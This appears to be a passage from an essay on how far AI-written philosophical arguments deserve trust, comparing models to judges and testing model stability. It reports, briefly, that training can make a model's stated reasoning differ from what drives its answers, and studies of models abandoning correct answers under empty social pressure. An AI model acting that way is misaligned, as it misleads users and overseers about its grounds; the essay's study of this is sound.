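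They also argue that training can make a model's written reasoning differ from what produces its answers, whether or not the developers intend this, and that people do not normally go through such training. The experiments on graders support the claim about models. The claim about people is weaker for lawyers, who spend years learning to put conclusions into an approved form.

Their most persuasive argument is that law and morality forbid us to inspect people's thoughts at will, while nothing comparable protects a model's internal activity. We accept unverified reasons from judges partly because we have no acceptable way to check them. We can check a model's reasons, at least in part, and a hidden bias in a widely used model would affect far more people than one judge's would.

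Whether the demand is fair also depends on what the reader wants from the text. A reader needs an accurate account of causes to find out whether a model gave an answer because its grader would reward it, or whether a judge ruled a certain way because of a bribe. But a reader who only wants an argument to evaluate doesn't need that account from either of them. It would be a double standard to dismiss a model's argument just because something else produced the conclusion, while accepting a judge's argument with the same defect.

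## How far should an AI system's argument for a philosophical conclusion be trusted?

Wasserstrom's reply to the realists carries over easily to AI systems. A model's argument can be sound even if the model reached its conclusion before it started writing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, consider the same reply on behalf of philosophers. On this view, it doesn't matter if a chemist first sees the structure of benzene in a dream, as long as the chemist can defend it to colleagues afterwards.

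No published work seems to apply the dispute about judges directly to AI-written philosophy. Researchers have studied judges, philosophers and language models separately, so applying findings about one to another requires inference.

The reply works for a computer-checked proof. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every line follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. The program rejects an invalid step whether a professor or a language model wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that without trusting the author.

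A program could also check a model's proof that five principles about populations conflict, but it couldn't check the model's choice of which principle to give up. That choice depends on how plausible each principle seems, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis think such judgments are one of the many points where bias can enter.

### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose a reader cannot verify the premises, and all she knows is that the model's argument convinced her. Probability theory says how much more confident she should become:

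posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing argument if the conclusion is true) / P(convincing argument if the conclusion is false).

The odds are the probability that the conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are her odds before she reads the argument, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards.

Suppose she starts at even odds, and the model can write a convincing argument for 80 per cent of true conclusions and 20 per cent of false ones. A convincing argument should then move her odds to 0.80/0.20 = 4, or 80 per cent confidence. A more skilful model might do so for 95 per cent of true conclusions and 90 per cent of false ones. Its argument should move her odds only to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is about 51 per cent confidence. These rates are invented, but they show how a model's skill in argument can make its arguments weaker evidence,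 because the second model would have convinced her nearly as often if the conclusion had been false.

The judge's opinion in the bicycle case has the same problem, since she could have written an equally good one for the inn. Asking for more arguments helps only a little. Five arguments from the more skilful model would raise the reader's confidence in the conclusion to about 57 per cent, even if the arguments were independent, which is unlikely when one model wrote them all.

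The formula ignores the argument's content, and a reader who can follow the argument may do much better than the formula implies. She may learn of a new consideration or notice that a step doesn't follow. If she can spot most bad arguments, false conclusions will convince her less often, so the arguments that do convince her will be better evidence for their conclusions. It therefore matters how well people, especially trained philosophers, can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones.

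### How well philosophers do

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show wide agreement on some questions, such as whether moral judgments express beliefs: 69 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that they do, and 21 per cent favoured the opposing view. But only 52 per cent favoured physicalism, roughly the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32 per cent rejected it. Philosophers split almost evenly, 41 per cent to 39 per cent, on whether sincerely judging an act to be right must give a person some motive to do it.

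If either answer to that last question is correct, about four in ten of these philosophers favoured a wrong one, presumably after finding arguments for it convincing. So even experts are convinced of false conclusions fairly often, at least on questions that philosophers still argue about.

Experts also respond to things that should not matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

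Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested whether experts would do better under favorable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, someone saves the five by switching the boxcar to a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves them by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor.

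Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts as morally equal if they read about the switch first, and 56 per cent did so if they read about it second. Half of all participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effect of order, and neither did familiarity with the puzzle or a previously stable opinion about it.

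Wording mattered even more. The participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble when the options were stated as deaths, but only 32 per cent did when the same options were stated as lives saved. David Mandel, a critic of such studies, suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second story each person read, but it was weaker.

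The evidence about principles is more mixed. In the earlier experiment, the share of philosophers who accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect was 62 per cent in one order and 46 per cent in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, which is no real difference. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other studies have since confirmed that order affects judgments about cases.

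Philosophers commonly use judgments about cases as premises. If a model's argument describes the hiker before the switch, a reader may accept a premise she would have rejected in the other order. This can happen without any attempt to manipulate the reader, and expertise would apparently offer little protection.

### Reasons that hide the real basis

Schwitzgebel and Ellis use "rationalization" in a narrower sense than most writers on judges. In their sense, a person rationalizes when they favour a conclusion because of something that is not good evidence for it, and the same thing then biases their search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 note in change instead of a $1 note. Dana decides that she may keep it because a couple of last week's papers were wet, an excuse she would not have accepted from anyone else.

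In their view, looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often harmless. Someone with good grounds for trusting an intuition may reasonably search for an argument that supports it. They object to rationalization partly because it wastes critics' effort. If a critic refutes Dana's point about the wet papers, she will find another excuse, because the wet papers were never her basis for keeping the money.

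Schwitzgebel and Ellis also answer the comparison with the benzene dream by arguing that philosophers often cannot tell a good argument from a bad one as reliably as chemists can test a proposed structure. And if many philosophers share a bias, weak arguments that suit it may survive their colleagues' scrutiny. Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that nobody has a straightforward way to measure how common rationalization is. They also mention an apparent exception. Peter Singer convinced some people that they should give most of their wealth to charity, and few of them can have wanted that conclusion.

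Language models learn philosophy largely from philosophers' writing. Kant argued that the law need not protect children born outside marriage, because they came into the world outside the law. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that prejudice led him to such conclusions and he fitted the arguments to them. If they are right, a model trained on Kant's text learns the argument without any record of the motive. Posner and Saran's point about judges' opinions, which never mention sympathy, seems to apply here too.

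### Do models keep the same views?

Dana keeps her conclusion even if her reasons are refuted. Language models often have the opposite fault and change a verdict without being given a reason.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is the study closest to philosophy. It tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a questionnaire covering 119 positions on matters such as free will, the source of morality and whether truth is relative. Adding the sentence "You are a philosopher" made the models somewhat more likely to answer that reality is spiritual. A 171-word text about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions.

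Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had six of the models talk to copies of themselves for sixty messages, with no assigned task. Afterwards the models endorsed determinism and moral relativism more often, and mechanical explanations of the world less often. People also change their minds in long conversations, sometimes for good reasons, and a model's questionnaire answers may differ from what it would defend at length. Still, a user who asks about free will at the end of a long chat may get a different answer from one who asks at the start. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that material a model reads for a task can have a similar effect, even when nobody is trying to persuade it.

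Studies of everyday morality are much larger. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models' verdicts varied on 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts.

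Changing the instructions had the largest effect. Only 35.7 per cent of verdicts were the same under all three sets of instructions. That figure probably overstates the instability, because the sample contained an unusually high share of dilemmas in which nobody was clearly to blame, and verdicts on those were the least stable. One of the three formats also produced free-form advice, and human readers often disagreed about which verdict it amounted to. But verdicts still matched only 67.6 per cent of the time between the two formats that required a fixed verdict.

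Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models questions such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and found that rewording 262 of the questions did not reliably change the answers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), reviewing earlier work on political and value surveys, reports that rewording affects larger models less than smaller ones, though it still affects them. Plausibly, rewording changes a model's answers more when the considerations are close than when the model has a strong preference. If so, we should expect the most trouble with disputed philosophical questions.

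Pressure from users is a separate problem. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models dropped 32 per cent of their correct answers when the favoured answer was wrong, and corrected 40 per cent of their mistakes when it was right. On moral questions, both figures were about 37 per cent. They conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

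The experiment gives weak support for that conclusion. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If the labels were unrelated to the models' answers, the two figures would be equal anyway. The experiment does show that an empty appeal to authority or popularity can change many moral answers. GPT-4o changed its answer in about one case in seven, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in about two in three. Asking the models to reason step by step made them change their answers more often, in both directions.

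Pressure can also push a model away from the user's view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong often attracted more blame. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that attempts to steer models' moral choices sometimes backfire. A user therefore cannot correct for her influence by assuming that the model has leaned her way.

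### Can a model tell which proposal is better?

If a user tells a model to defend free will, it will do so whether or not people have free will, so its defence is not in itself evidence that they do. If she asks an open question and the model picks a side, its choice may be some evidence for that side, depending on how well the model can judge arguments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a related ability, comparing proposals for AI safety research. As in philosophy, experts in this field have to compare proposals without an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

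The authors estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50. The uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so even that score may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other work.

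Baig and colleagues had to work hard to get labels that people agreed on, because the researchers' preferences matched an estimated 53 per cent of the time before discussion. The labels also record opinions, not which projects succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would score poorly. But nothing suggests that these models had better judgment. If the same holds in philosophy, models can write arguments that experts take seriously but can't reliably tell which are good. Such a model would resemble the one in the formula that convinces readers of 90 per cent of false conclusions.

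### Why eight models may count as one

Some of what Llewellyn called steadying factors have counterparts in an AI system. A model has learned the accepted ways of arguing, works from a fixed text and can set out its grounds. Users can get opposing arguments by asking another model for objections, and can approximate a group decision by polling several models. A model does not have to please voters to stay in office, although training may have taught it to please a grader. But it has no colleagues who came to the question by a different route, and no losing party will appeal its conclusion on a philosophical question such as free will.

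Polling several models can take the place of consulting colleagues only if the models' mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose eight advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and all eight say yes. If yes and no were equally likely at the start and the advisers' mistakes are independent, the odds of yes rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26, which makes yes 96 per cent likely to be right. If the advisers all learned from one teacher and always answer alike, eight answers are no more evidence than one, and yes is only 60 per cent likely to be right.

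Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that their eight models, from six companies, are "not independent draws" because they share training data and methods. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions. They all endorsed the claim that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. Some people believe this, but hardly anyone would become 96 per cent sure of it on learning that eight language models had endorsed it.

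Agreement between models is more informative when they often disagree. For example, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B favoured putting the group before the individual, so their agreement with an American model on a question about duties to one's community would be somewhat stronger evidence. Human experts are not independent either, since philosophers read the same books and teach each other's students, but they did at least grow up in different places and have different things at stake.

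### Caputo's comparison of judges and models

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) develops the comparison between judges and models further than any other work. It is about alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, rather than whether to believe their philosophical arguments. In Caputo's account, a model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt much as a judge extends precedent to a new dispute. When several extensions fit equally well, Dworkin's judge chooses between them using principles such as justice and fairness. For some models, the choice depends on a written list of principles that developers use in training, a method called Constitutional AI.

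Caputo thinks the weakness of this method is that its principles are vague. If developers tell a model to do what is "good for humanity", the model has to interpret the phrase, and its interpretation depends on the training data in ways that are hard to trace. Dworkin conceded that judges' choices between values similarly become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". A model that argues against creating a person who will suffer may likewise state a principle about harm clearly without explaining why it interpreted the principle as it did.

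Caputo's remedy is to let members of the public decide many concrete cases, so that their decisions give the principles a more definite meaning. That should help, but as Oliphant argued, a set of decisions always fits more than one rule. Caputo recognizes this problem and, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, says that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways. Caputo hopes people can also teach a model which similarities matter.

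Caputo also suggests using a model to check judges. Society could agree on principles without knowing which cases they would decide, train a model on them, and use it to assess whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of the precedents. This check might catch a ruling that no reading of the precedents supports. But both opinions in the bicycle case would pass, because both are plausible.

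A model can favor some conclusions even if it isn't trying to reach them. Caputo expects models to be more objective than judges because they are not trying to reach particular political results, but also notes that they tend to repeat whichever view is most common in their training data. Later training can also add a slant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared one Llama model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and found that the assistant version described the world as less good, safe and alive. They tested only one such pair, so the cause remains uncertain.

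The comparison with judges also fails in two ways that matter for philosophy. A judge has to decide a case even when two opposing opinions are equally good, so we can forgive her for choosing on a hunch. A model's answer can be that the arguments are evenly balanced. A court's decision also changes the law. After 1889, murderers could not inherit from their victims in New York, whether or not Earl's argument was sound, but a model's verdict on free will doesn't affect whether people have it.

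### Four checks on one answer

Newcomb's problem is a useful test case because philosophers know the arguments well and still disagree. A very reliable predictor has put two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The predictor has already acted. Do you take only the closed box, or both?

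The argument for taking only the closed box is that it pays more on average. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only that box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The argument for taking both is that your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever it contains.

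In the PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent of philosophers favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 39 per cent favoured taking two. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by 73 per cent to 21. This may reflect their expertise or the views that drew them to the subject. Philosophers still publish papers on the problem, such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

Suppose a model recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the choice cannot affect their contents. A user could first change details that should not matter, such as by turning the dollars into euros, reversing the order of the options, replacing "you" with "Maria", or mentioning that she herself would take one box. She should also run the original question many times to see how much the answer varies without any changes. If the model recommends both boxes in 45 of 50 runs of the original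 question, but in only 20 of 50 when she mentions her own view, then her view is influencing the answer and the stated argument doesn't fully explain it. Posner and Saran varied the defendant's character to test for this kind of influence.

An answer that stays the same through all of these changes may still be wrong, because a fixed bias would persist through them too. People also have to agree on which details are irrelevant, and in Newcomb's problem that is part of the dispute. Lowering the predictor's accuracy from 99 to 50 per cent makes no difference to someone who reasons that the boxes' contents are already fixed. But for someone who compares average winnings, it makes taking both boxes the better choice, with an average of $501,000 against $500,000 for taking one.

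The user can also remove the premise the model cited. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether a person would have been just as confident without the stated justification. Here, the user can change the story so that the predictor fills the closed box a minute after the choice, according to what the person actually took. The argument for taking both boxes no longer works, because the choice now affects the contents. If the model still recommends taking both, its recommendation probably didn't depend on the premise.

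If a model switches to one box, its verdict depends on something in the changed passage. The switch does not show that the original premise was a good reason, because both schools of decision theory recommend one box in the new story. A model that does not switch might have another good argument or have mistaken the story for the familiar version. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer their question as a useful sign of rationalization but not as proof of it.

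They doubt that people can find their own biases through introspection, but allow that exposure to counterarguments may help. The user could start a fresh conversation with the same model, ask for the best case for taking one box at the same length, and give both texts to readers who do not know which option the model originally chose. If they find the two equally convincing, she should give little weight to having found the first one convincing. Human readers would be a safer choice than other models, given the scores on TASTE.

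Even if readers don't know which option the model chose, their own opinions can influence which text they prefer, because each text has to say how many boxes to take. Their preference may also reflect how much good writing about each side the model has learned from. A single comparison can't provide the two rates in the formula. Researchers would need many questions with known answers to estimate those rates, and few such questions in philosophy are still debated.

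Finally, the user can ask the model to state its principle, use it to predict the model's answers to new cases, and check those predictions. Suppose the model argues for taking both boxes on the principle that you should choose whatever leaves you best off, given the facts you cannot affect. The user could then describe two copies of a program in separate rooms. Each copy can either press a button to receive $1,000 or leave it alone, which gives the other copy $1,000,000. Neither can affect what the other does, so under the principle each should press. If the model says they should leave the buttons alone, it is not following the principle it gave.

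She should write down her predictions beforehand and compare them with those of a cruder rule, such as that the model always sides with most decision theorists. Otherwise she may credit the principle for predictions that the cruder rule would also have got right. Someone who always guessed "reverse", for example, did well at forecasting Supreme Court decisions. Invented cases are better tests than famous ones, which the model may answer from memory. A failed prediction is not always a bad sign, because a thoughtful person might also drop the principle on seeing where it leads. Even if the principle predicts every answer, it may still be false.

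A careful philosopher who takes both boxes and one who takes only one could both pass all four checks if the blind readers happened to be sympathetic, yet at least one of them is wrong. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for arguing for their favourite theory without saying how they would measure which theory does best. Taking one box does much better if the measure is how much money each kind of person ends up with, but taking both does better by $1,000 if the measure is how much the choice itself adds to what is already there. A model's argument will normally assume one of these measures, and the reader can't use the checks to decide whether to accept that measure.
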